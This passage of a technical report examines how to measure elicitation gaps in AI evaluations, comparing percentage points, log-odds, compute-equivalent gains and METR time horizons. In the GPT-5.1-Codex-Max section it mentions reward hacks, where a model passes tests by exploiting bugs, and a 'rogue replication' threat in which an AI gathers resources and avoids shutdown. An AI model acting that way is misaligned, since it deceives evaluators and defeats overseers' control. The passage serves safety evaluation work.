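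AISI has published software for this kind of analysis. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) use multilevel models, which group attempts within tasks and tasks within subject areas. They say these models can estimate the effect of elicitation directly, for example by comparing scaffolds. The models can also handle fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, because results from one group of tasks inform the estimates for similar groups. A task the AI model always fails then gets an estimated success rate that is low but above zero, so its log-odds are finite. If the AI model fails every task, however, there are no successes to inform the estimates, and they depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

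The evaluator needs the result of each attempt at each task, ideally with several attempts per task under both setups. Outsiders rarely have this, since developers often publish only averages. Estimating how difficult the tasks are takes more data still:

- Sun and colleagues ran 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times on each question. They left out one model at a time to check the estimates and concluded that 12 models were enough. For agent benchmarks they relied on existing results from between 15 and 66 models.
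- *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It warns that there are often few models compared with the number of questions, which limits how precisely anyone can estimate the difficulties. It suggests using the probability that a model assigns to each answer, which contains more information than right or wrong. This works for multiple-choice questions if the evaluator can see the probabilities, but not for a long task that an agent carries out in many steps.

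An evaluator who only wants the elicitation gap can use rough estimates of task difficulty, because the difficulties cancel when the model attempts the same tasks with both setups. The most useful tasks are those the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses this to choose questions suited to each model, and reports the model's ability instead of its accuracy.

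Average scores also hide differences that appear in task-level results. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, fitted related statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. *New Report*, a summary of this work by NIST, the US standards agency, compares two sets of tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are valid. The language models averaged about 83% on each set. Their scores varied more from question to question on the tables, while on the arguments they were less consistent when they repeated the same question. The same gain in log-odds on every question would therefore raise the average more on the arguments than on the tables.

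NIST found that these models usually gave narrower margins of error than simpler methods but required more assumptions. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, such as that better elicitation helped about equally across tasks. If it didn't, it is better to report a separate gain for each kind of task.

If the threshold is set as a pass rate, the evaluator also has to use the fitted model to predict the pass rate on each task with and without the better setup, then average the predictions across tasks. Daniel and colleagues describe the equivalent procedure for medical trials. So an evaluator can estimate the gap in log-odds, where one number may describe the whole suite, and still report the result in percentage points.

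None of this can make up for missing tasks. Sun and colleagues prove that a benchmark with no questions in the difficulty range where a model improved can fail to show the improvement, however many times the evaluator repeats the test. Many of the 25 popular benchmarks they examined had wide gaps in difficulty.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same formula to whole benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale of general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used each model's average score on a benchmark because results for individual questions were often unavailable.

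In the ECI formula, the log-odds of a model's expected score are α(C − D), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores. This works only if enough models have taken more than one benchmark, since these overlaps show which benchmarks are harder. The units are arbitrary because shifting or stretching the whole scale leaves the predictions unchanged, as *BRIDGE* (2026) notes of item response scales in general. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It acknowledges that an ECI value is abstract on its own, and publishes curves that convert it into expected benchmark scores.

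Slopes differ between benchmarks, so a unit of log-odds does not mean the same thing on each. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which are equally difficult but have slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 145, its expected score rises from 39% to 49% on WeirdML, a gain of about 0.4 in log-odds, and from 25% to 48% on ARC-AGI, a gain of about 1.0. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as reflecting how widely a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. We would expect this from non-collapsibility, since the average score on a varied suite responds less to the same improvement.

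The index was not designed to measure elicitation gaps. Ho and colleagues left out many of the scaffolds that people have built for one coding benchmark, and they kept only the highest score when they had results from several test settings. A developer could still run a model on several benchmarks with its original setup and a better one, then estimate the model's capability under each setup. The difference between the two estimates would be an elicitation gap in ECI points, which accounts for the benchmarks' different slopes.

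Ho and colleagues also tested whether the logistic curve was necessary by replacing it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. Between those limits, equal gains in capability give equal gains in percentage points. The line fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the curve, so the data do not favour log-odds over percentage points for whole benchmarks. Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can turn many steep curves into a nearly straight line, so this result is weak evidence about individual tasks, where the argument for log-odds is stronger.

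## The case for multiples of training compute

A gain in percentage points or log-odds is specific to one benchmark, but training compute offers a way to compare gains across benchmarks. If better prompting improves a model as much as training it with five times the compute would, the elicitation gap is 5x. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this multiple the compute-equivalent gain. They wanted a common unit because five percentage points on one test may reflect a much larger improvement than five on another. They chose training compute because research on scaling laws, which relate training resources to model performance, had found that compute closely tracks general ability.

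The unit is also practical for developers, who have to decide how much compute to spend on each new model. A gap of 5x suggests that today's model, with better elicitation, could match a future model trained with five times the compute but without the better elicitation. Anthropic has used this unit to set a safety buffer of 6x.

### How to calculate the gain

Davidson and colleagues define the gain in four steps:

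1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The models should be compute-optimal, meaning that no other balance between model size and training data would give the same performance for less compute.

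The researchers took their data from other papers. Usually they looked for a small model that, with the enhancement, beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. For instance, one team had a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters write 100 answers to each maths problem, and a second model, called a verifier, pick the best. This beat a version with 175 billion parameters that answered without a verifier. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26x.

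Most of the surveyed techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute by more than 5x would, and some were equivalent to more than 20x. Any fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, although some techniques made the model take 100 times as much compute to run. These results come from models released in 2023 or earlier. They also tend to be high because the method keeps the largest gain it finds on each benchmark unless there is a specific reason to reject it. The gain from a single technique can vary widely between tasks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, gained more than 20x on factual questions and nothing on translation.

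### Converting points and log-odds into compute

With results from models of several sizes, an evaluator can calculate the gain from a fitted curve. Suppose the score rises in a straight line with the natural logarithm of training compute:

score = a + b ln C

Better elicitation adds Δ points. To get the same score without it, the developer would need compute C′ such that b ln C′ − b ln C = Δ. Dividing by b gives ln(C′/C) = Δ/b, so:

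C′/C = exp(Δ/b)

If the log-odds of success rise by k for each unit increase in ln C, where C is training compute, then a gain of L in log-odds is equivalent to multiplying training compute by exp(L/k).

Davidson and colleagues used the straight line to estimate the value of process supervision, a better way of training verifiers. Earlier verifiers learned only from whether the final answer was right. With process supervision, a verifier learns from people's judgements of every step of the reasoning. This raised accuracy on a maths benchmark by about 8 points. Without process supervision, a smaller model scored 52% and a model with roughly 200 times its training compute scored 72%. If 200 times the compute adds 20 points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

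The log-odds formula gives a similar answer here. A rise from 52% to 60% comes to about 7x. But a rise from 72% to 80% would come to about 15x, whereas the straight line gives 8x for any 8 points. (These log-odds figures are illustrative and not from the paper.)

A much less certain estimate is for LATS, a scaffold that lets a model explore many possible sequences of actions and reflect on its failures. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 with ordinary prompting, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that it had taken ten times as much compute to train. LATS scored 39 points higher than an earlier agent (71 versus 32), so they calculated that the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of 10^(39/15), or about 400. They describe this as very uncertain because they inferred the relationship between compute and score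 from two data points.

The line for process supervision also rests on two data points, but the 8-point gain lies well within the 20 points between them. The LATS gain is 2.6 times the difference used to draw its line, which magnifies any error. If GPT-4 had taken 5 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, the LATS estimate would fall to about 66x, and if it had taken 20 times as much, the estimate would rise to about 2,400x. Halving or doubling the 200x compute ratio used for process supervision only moves that estimate to about 6x or 11x.

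The same conversion works for METR's 2024 results. OpenAI's post-training improved METR's best agent by 26 points, about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. If that switch represents ten times the compute, the further 8 points METR gained from scaffolding are equivalent to 10^(8/26), or about 2x, the compute. The margin of error on that gain, roughly 0 to 16 points, becomes 1x to 4x. The calculation is rough because the two models probably differed in more than compute.

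### Flat curves and impossible tasks

A high compute-equivalent gain can mean that elicitation helped a lot or that extra training compute helped very little. Suppose better elicitation adds 10 points. If ten times the compute would also add 10 points, the gain is 10x. If it would add 5 points, the gain is 100x, and if it would add 1 point, the gain is ten billion. As the benefit of extra compute approaches zero, the gain approaches infinity, even though elicitation still adds the same 10 points. Davidson and colleagues got some implausibly large figures like this for Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers.

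The formula gives nonsense when larger models do worse than smaller ones. On Aqua, a set of algebra questions, a model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than one with 52 billion. Chain-of-thought prompting raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points, but the fitted curve gave the smaller model a gain of 0.05x, equivalent to a 95% cut in its training compute.

The result also depends on which model family the curve comes from. Davidson and colleagues first estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting at about 9x on two maths benchmarks, using Google's PaLM models. The largest PaLM had too little training data for its size, so its extra compute improved performance less than it should have, which inflated the estimate. When they repeated the calculation with Anthropic models that were probably better trained, the gain was between 1.2x and 2x on the seven datasets other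 than Aqua. Most of these datasets involved less mathematics, which also explains part of the difference.

Some tasks are impossible without a scaffold, however much compute went into training the model. A model that can only produce text can't run code or operate laboratory equipment. For these tasks no C′ exists, so the gain has no meaningful value. Many dangerous-capability evaluations test agents, so this is a serious limitation for them. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agents instead of comparing an agent with a bare model. An evaluator could then ask how much more training compute a model in a simple scaffold would need to match one in a better scaffold, provided the simple scaffold allows some success.

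### Combining gains and forecasting them

Multiplying the gains from separate techniques may overstate what an attacker could achieve with all of them. Davidson and colleagues suspected this but had too little data to check. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later measured the effect for changes to how models are built and trained, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Multiplying the individual gains predicted a total of 21.7x, but the changes together gave only 7.9x. Prompts and scaffolds may combine differently, but an evaluator who multiplies gains without testing the combination could easily conclude that a model is close to a threshold when it is not.

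SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment, tried to forecast how compute-equivalent gains would grow as people invented new techniques. Such a forecast would help a developer judge the risk of releasing a model's weights or having them stolen. SaferAI produced only very rough estimates and concluded that the data were insufficient. For future work, it gave high priority to testing how well techniques combine and to measuring performance directly on benchmarks relevant to dangerous capabilities, instead of relying on the compute-equivalent gain. A developer making a threshold decision about biological weapons needs to know how much an enhancement helps with biology, which a 10x gain measured on a maths benchmark doesn't show.

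### Gains that change with scale

A single multiple fully describes a technique only if it is the same for small and large models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) therefore separates compute-dependent advances, whose main benefits appear only with more compute, from compute-independent ones.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. They trained small models of both kinds and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 (after subtracting the part that no model could remove), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By contrast, various improvements made to transformers since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every scale tested.

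The largest models in these experiments had only about 29 million parameters, so the results provide little direct evidence about today's models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises the study's extrapolation to much larger training runs for this reason. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and scaffolding, but their results show that an evaluator shouldn't assume a gain measured on a small model will hold for a large one.

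Some evidence suggests that elicitation has the same problem. Davidson and colleagues note that chain-of-thought prompting often helps larger models more, and that small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. In the Anthropic data, though, the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting hardly changed between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters, except on Aqua.

When a gain changes with scale, two reasonable definitions of it give different values. Davidson and colleagues measure how much more compute the original model would need to match the enhanced one. Others measure how much less compute the enhanced model would need to match the original one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* uses the second definition when it describes a 2x gain as reaching the same loss with half the compute. Suppose better elicitation adds 10 points at the current scale, and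 each unit of ln C adds 5 points without it but 8 points with it. The original model would need exp(10/5), or about 7.4, times as much compute to match the enhanced model. The enhanced model would drop to the original score if its compute were cut by a factor of exp(10/8), or about 3.5. A report of "a 5x gain" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies which definition they used.

The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same efficient mixture-of-experts design. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary transformers. Similarly, the gap from a new scaffold will look larger if the evaluator compares the scaffold with a bare prompt than with last year's best agent.

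### Uncertainty in the slope

Even without these complications, the slope of the scaling curve is hard to estimate, and small errors in it have large effects because it sits in an exponent. Ho and colleagues' benchmark index supports the log-odds formula. Capability on that index determines the log-odds of each benchmark score and rises linearly with ln C. The slope k for a benchmark is therefore the benchmark's own slope, α, multiplied by the increase in capability per unit of ln C.

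Ho and colleagues estimated that increase from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. It was 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. They could not explain why the last figure was so low. For illustration, on a benchmark with an α of 2, k would be 0.40 using the Llama 2 figure and 0.24 using the Llama 3.1 figure. A gain of 1.0 in log-odds would then be worth 12x training compute in the first case and 65x in the second. If a developer kept its tipping point at 30x and used the new slope only to convert the gap, it would pass in the first case and fail in the second.

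### Training compute and inference budgets

AISI's studies of token budgets also report multiples of compute, but these refer to the inference budget, not to compute-equivalent gains. An attacker with access to a model can give it 25 times as many tokens, whereas a 25x compute-equivalent gain only describes how much a model has improved, expressed as an increase in training compute.

Converting between the two requires an exchange rate. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord derives rough rates from two earlier studies and from charts OpenAI published about its reasoning models. He distinguishes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

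| Kind of compute | Increase needed for about the same improvement |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 100x |
| Inference | 1,000x |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000x |

At these rates, raising an inference multiple to the power of 2/3 gives the equivalent multiple of pre-training compute. In AISI's hypothetical example, the rise from 5% to 30% took 25 times the inference budget, which is equivalent to about 8.5 times the pre-training compute (25^(2/3); not AISI's calculation). A developer who compared the 25x with a safety buffer stated in training compute would overestimate the gap by a factor of about three.

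The rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence on reinforcement learning is thin, since it comes from a few points on charts with some of the numbers removed. It also cites a study in which a better reinforcement-learning algorithm more than doubled the slope.

The exchange rate for inference also varies by task, and sometimes extra inference can't make up for weaker training at all. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5, answering directly, with cheaper models that used extra computation in several ways. In mathematics, the cheaper model Flash solved 52 of 60 problems to Opus's 57. The cheaper alternative completed 82 of 160 workflow tasks to Opus's 148, and 3 of 30 command-line tasks to Opus's 13. An exchange rate based on mathematics would be badly wrong for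 the command-line tasks, which are closer to what a hacking agent does.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Reasoning models make the two kinds of multiple harder to separate, because their training teaches them to use longer thinking. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much extra pre-training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of earlier GPT models and found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, the gain was about 9x. Across several models and benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central figure of 10x.

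For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Since these gains multiply, an even split of a 10x gain would be roughly 3x from each. An evaluator who tested such a model with little time to think would miss the 3x from thinking, but an attacker could recover it by changing a setting. The researchers warn that their estimates rest on little data and on guesses about which models share pre-training.

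They also point out that a very large gain may describe a "purely fictional hypothetical", because there isn't enough text to pre-train a frontier model with many orders of magnitude more compute. A gap of 400x or 1,000x is then hard to interpret as anything more specific than "large".

The term "training compute" has become ambiguous. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it, so including post-training in the total made little difference. That changed as they expanded reinforcement learning. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which Ord reproduces, suggests that the company used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was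 better at many tasks.

"Ten times the training compute" could therefore mean ten times the pre-training, ten times the reinforcement learning or ten times both, with different effects on performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) noted that the evidence for scaling laws concerns pre-training compute and not fine-tuning. Developers also train small models on the output of larger ones, which is called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. This is a gain of more than 30x only if the compute used to train BERT is left out.

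A developer can still measure the gap in multiples of training compute if it specifies pre-training compute and keeps everything else fixed. It would pre-train a series of models of different sizes with the same method, give each the same kind of post-training, and test them all with both the old and the new elicitation. Davidson and colleagues recommended similar controlled experiments in 2023. Outsiders can rarely run them because they seldom know how much compute a frontier model used or have access to smaller models made the same way.

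## The case for multiples of task length

Few people outside AI companies know what five times the training compute would do for a model, but most have some idea of what a skilled worker can do in an afternoon. METR's time horizon measures a model's capability in skilled human working time. It is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. If better elicitation raises a model's horizon from two hours to six, the elicitation gap is a horizon multiplier of 3x.

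A later METR note on the method's limits, written by one of the original study's main authors, still defends the horizon as "an intuitive measure of AI capability compared to humans". A multiplier can also be converted into calendar time. METR estimates that the horizons of leading models have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so an elicitation gap of 2x equals a little over four months of progress.

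### How METR estimates the horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays professionals to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to each model's results:

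ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so p is 50%. The slope, β, determines how quickly the log-odds fall as tasks get longer. This is the Rasch formula with an added slope and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h/4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. Anyone who knows both horizons can therefore work out the slope:

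β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

### From multipliers to log-odds

Suppose better elicitation multiplies the horizon by m and leaves the slope unchanged. Replacing h with mh in METR's formula gives:

β(ln(mh) − ln t) = β(ln h − ln t) + β ln m

A horizon multiplier of m adds β ln m to the log-odds at every task length. Conversely, a gain of L in log-odds multiplies the horizon by exp(L/β). This is the formula for training compute with β in place of k, and it has the same weakness when the curve is flat.

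Internal figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allow a rough test of whether gains are equal at different task lengths. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's coding agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In log-odds, the gains are 1.05 and 1.28 (this report's conversion, not OpenAI's). The gains are similar, but the longer tasks gained more, so the slope of success against task length became somewhat shallower. Newer models probably contributed more to these gains than elicitation did, and two groups of tasks are too few to settle the question.

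The curve also describes an average over tasks of the same length, not each task. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. When a model attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time. If the attempts were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right chance for each task, this would happen about 60% of the time.

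Like other log-odds gains calculated from averages, β ln m is therefore probably smaller than the gain on a typical task, but it still describes fairly well how the average success rate changes at each length.

### What an hour means

The hours measure human work, not how long the AI takes. METR says that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. Its human testers averaged about five years of relevant experience but, like new contractors, had little or no background on the particular project. Someone who already knew the project would often be faster, so a model with a 20-hour horizon can't necessarily do what an established employee does in half a week.

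Task length is easy to understand, but readers can easily take it too literally. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, because METR chose ones with clear instructions that a computer can score. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to argue that projections based on such benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

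### METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In November 2025 METR used the horizon to judge the danger from OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and from models OpenAI might develop in the following six months. It considered whether they could speed up AI researchers' work more than tenfold, and whether they could carry out "rogue replication", in which an AI acquires the resources it needs to run without humans and avoids being shut down.

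METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected OpenAI's past progress forward on pessimistic assumptions, including that the company might have had models this capable 60 days earlier. This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Since other methods might give higher figures, METR adopted an upper bound of 20 hours, which it still judged to be below the level needed for either danger.

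The tipping point is therefore a multiplier of more than 20/2.7, or 7.4x. METR chose 20 hours to allow for future models and not for poor elicitation, but the comparison works for both. If better elicitation could raise the horizon of the existing model fivefold, METR's judgement about that model would still stand. At the 131-day doubling time, 7.4x is about a year of progress. Starting from the top of the confidence interval instead of the central estimate, the tipping point is only known to exceed 3.4x. (These multipliers are not in METR's report.)

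METR could also explain its judgement with examples. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still fail at least half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it or writing an efficient solver for a complicated version of tic-tac-toe. METR added that agents tend to do worse in messy real settings than on its benchmarks. For example, earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Readers can disagree with this reasoning, which would be much harder if METR had said only that the model was 30 percentage points below a threshold.

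METR then checked whether its estimate was much too low. Two of the checks concerned scoring:

| Treatment of the results | 50% horizon | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2h 42m | 1x |
| Leave out 7 faulty tasks | 3h 28m | 1.3x |
| Count reward hacks as successes | 3h 50m | 1.4x |
| Both changes | 5h 15m | 1.9x |

A reward hack is a run that the model passes by cheating, for example by exploiting a bug in the test. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's staff confirmed 14 and marked them as failures. Counting those 14 as successes would raise the raw pass rate across the 385 runs by less than 4 percentage points, but it multiplies the horizon by 1.4. The faulty tasks had ambiguous instructions or assumed tools that the agent lacked. METR looked for faults only in failed runs, so this correction is biased towards a longer horizon.

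Even with both changes, the central estimate is well below 20 hours, but the top of the confidence interval rises to 17.4 hours, which leaves a margin of only about 1.15x.

METR also looked for signs of under-elicitation in the ordinary sense. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. It also tried Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for programming, and estimated a horizon of less than an hour with it. The horizon with METR's scaffold was more than 2.7 times as long, although the two sets of tasks were not identical. An evaluator who had used only the developer's scaffold would have had a large elicitation gap without knowing it. METR thought a better scaffold was possible but unlikely to change the conclusion. It also relied on OpenAI's unverified assurance that the company had shared any techniques known to improve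 performance drastically.

These checks found nothing close to 7.4x, but the task suite might not have been able to measure such a large gain. To estimate the longest horizon it could measure, METR imagined an agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. METR warned that choosing the luckiest agent for each task made these figures too high, yet both are still below 20 hours.

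### What 7.4x is worth in log-odds

METR put the 80% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at about 30 minutes. The 50% horizon is 5.4 times as long, so β is ln 4/ln 5.4, or about 0.82. A multiplier of 7.4x then adds 0.82 × ln 7.4, or about 1.65, to the log-odds. The fitted curve gives these success rates before and after such a gain:

| Task length | Before | After 7.4x |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 95% |
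| 2h 42m | 50% | 84% |
| 20 hours | 16% | 50% |
| About 720 hours | 1% | 5% |

These conversions are illustrative and not METR's. A 7.4x gain is large for tasks near the model's horizon, but it adds only four percentage points on a task where the model starts at 1%. On this curve, such a task would take a person about 18 working weeks. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the last row is an extrapolation, although some shorter tasks may be just as hard for the model.

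The conversion also depends on the slope, β. Elsewhere in the same report, METR expected the 80% horizon of future models to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon. That implies a β of 1, which would make 7.4x convert to 2.0 in log-odds instead of 1.65.

Slopes differ between models too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original time horizons for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, so its β is about 0.58. A gain of 1.65 in log-odds would multiply its horizon by about 17, to roughly 80 hours. A 7.4x multiplier would add only 1.17 to its log-odds, enough to raise its success rate on a task from 50% to 76%. An evaluator who applied the same tipping multiplier to both models would allow for a much larger improvement in log-odds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max than for Claude Opus 4.5.

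Any multiplier should also come with a success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 1.8 times as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's at a 50% success rate but slightly shorter at 80%. The choice of success rate makes no difference if elicitation leaves the slope of the success curve unchanged, since every horizon is then multiplied by the same amount. If the slope changes, the 80% horizon is more relevant to a danger like rogue replication, which requires a model to do many things reliably.

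METR doesn't publish horizons for even higher success rates. According to the note on the method's limits, a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

### When a gain registers as a loss

In March 2026 METR published a note on how much its horizons depend on the way it fits the curve. METR had just corrected a mistake that made the slopes too shallow, and the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The slopes of 0.82 and 0.58 come from horizons published before the correction, so both are probably somewhat too low.

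The note compares about a dozen ways of fitting the data. For Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon of any model METR had tested, reasonable choices changed that horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Estimates for most other models were less sensitive, because METR had more tasks that were too hard for them.

A serious problem with measuring an elicitation gap this way is that the multiplier can fall below 1 even when a model's results are strictly better. When METR altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, a multiplier of 0.75x.

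This happened because METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. A few careless failures there fit the curve badly, so the fitting procedure makes the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, giving a longer 50% horizon. Removing the failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the 50% horizon but almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

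A better prompt could also lower the 50% horizon if it mainly stopped careless mistakes on short tasks. An evaluator who looked only at that horizon might conclude the prompt had made the model worse and go back to the weaker setup. The note on the method's limits describes a similar problem, in which better performance on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

The simplest remedy is to use one slope for all models. Of the methods METR tried, this best predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope did better than METR's usual method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

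A fixed slope also helps in measuring elicitation, because the horizon then always moves in the same direction as the weighted pass rate, as long as the evaluator uses the same slope before and after elicitation. Setting the derivative of METR's likelihood formula to zero shows that, with the slope fixed, the best-fitting horizon is the one at which the curve's predicted pass rate for the whole suite equals the observed pass rate, with both weighted as METR weights its tasks. Any extra success raises the observed pass rate, so it must also raise the horizon.

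### Whether equal multiples are equal gains

In METR's formula, each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by letting difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

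For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the straight line works reasonably well between 2 hours 42 minutes and 20 hours. The slope is less certain because both models' 80% horizons fall at the edge of the flat stretch. If success rates hardly change with length there, a small error in the success rate can greatly change the 80% horizon and therefore β.

A result from Nguyen and Fithian also supports using multipliers. Their method gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores match the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). A 2x difference between METR's figures therefore reflects about the same difference in ability anywhere on the scale, even where the hours are misleading, so the multiplier may be a better measure than the hours.

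Errors in the task lengths also partly cancel in a multiplier. If METR's times are all 25% too long, the horizons before and after elicitation are both 25% too long, and their ratio is correct. But most errors are not so uniform. The March 2026 note estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within about 3x of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within 4x. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged suite, and used estimates for the rest. The note suggests that METR's times for the longest tasks are probably too long. Correcting them might reduce the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

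Measurement errors don't cancel this way in the tipping point if the evaluator has set a fixed limit, such as 20 hours. A model measured at 12 hours would have a tipping point of 1.7x. If its real horizon is 30% shorter, or 8.4 hours, the correct tipping point is 2.4x. Overestimating the horizon makes the evaluator too cautious, but underestimating it would make a model look safer than it is.

Small elicitation gaps are hard to measure even on a fixed set of tasks. When METR moved to new testing software, it compared the old and new setups on its original suite. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes in the old setup and 6.0 in the new one (a ratio of about 1.5x), while o3 had 94 minutes in the old setup and 78 in the new one (about 1.2x). Both models' task scores were significantly higher in the old setup. On the enlarged suite, the difference for GPT-4o shrank to one minute, and o3 did slightly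 better in the new setup. A reported elicitation gap of 1.2x on METR's tasks is therefore weak evidence that the gap exists.

### Horizons above 16 hours

Five months after METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 20 hours no longer looked distant. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Twenty hours is about 1.7 times the central estimate, but the top of the interval is more than three times 20 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended.

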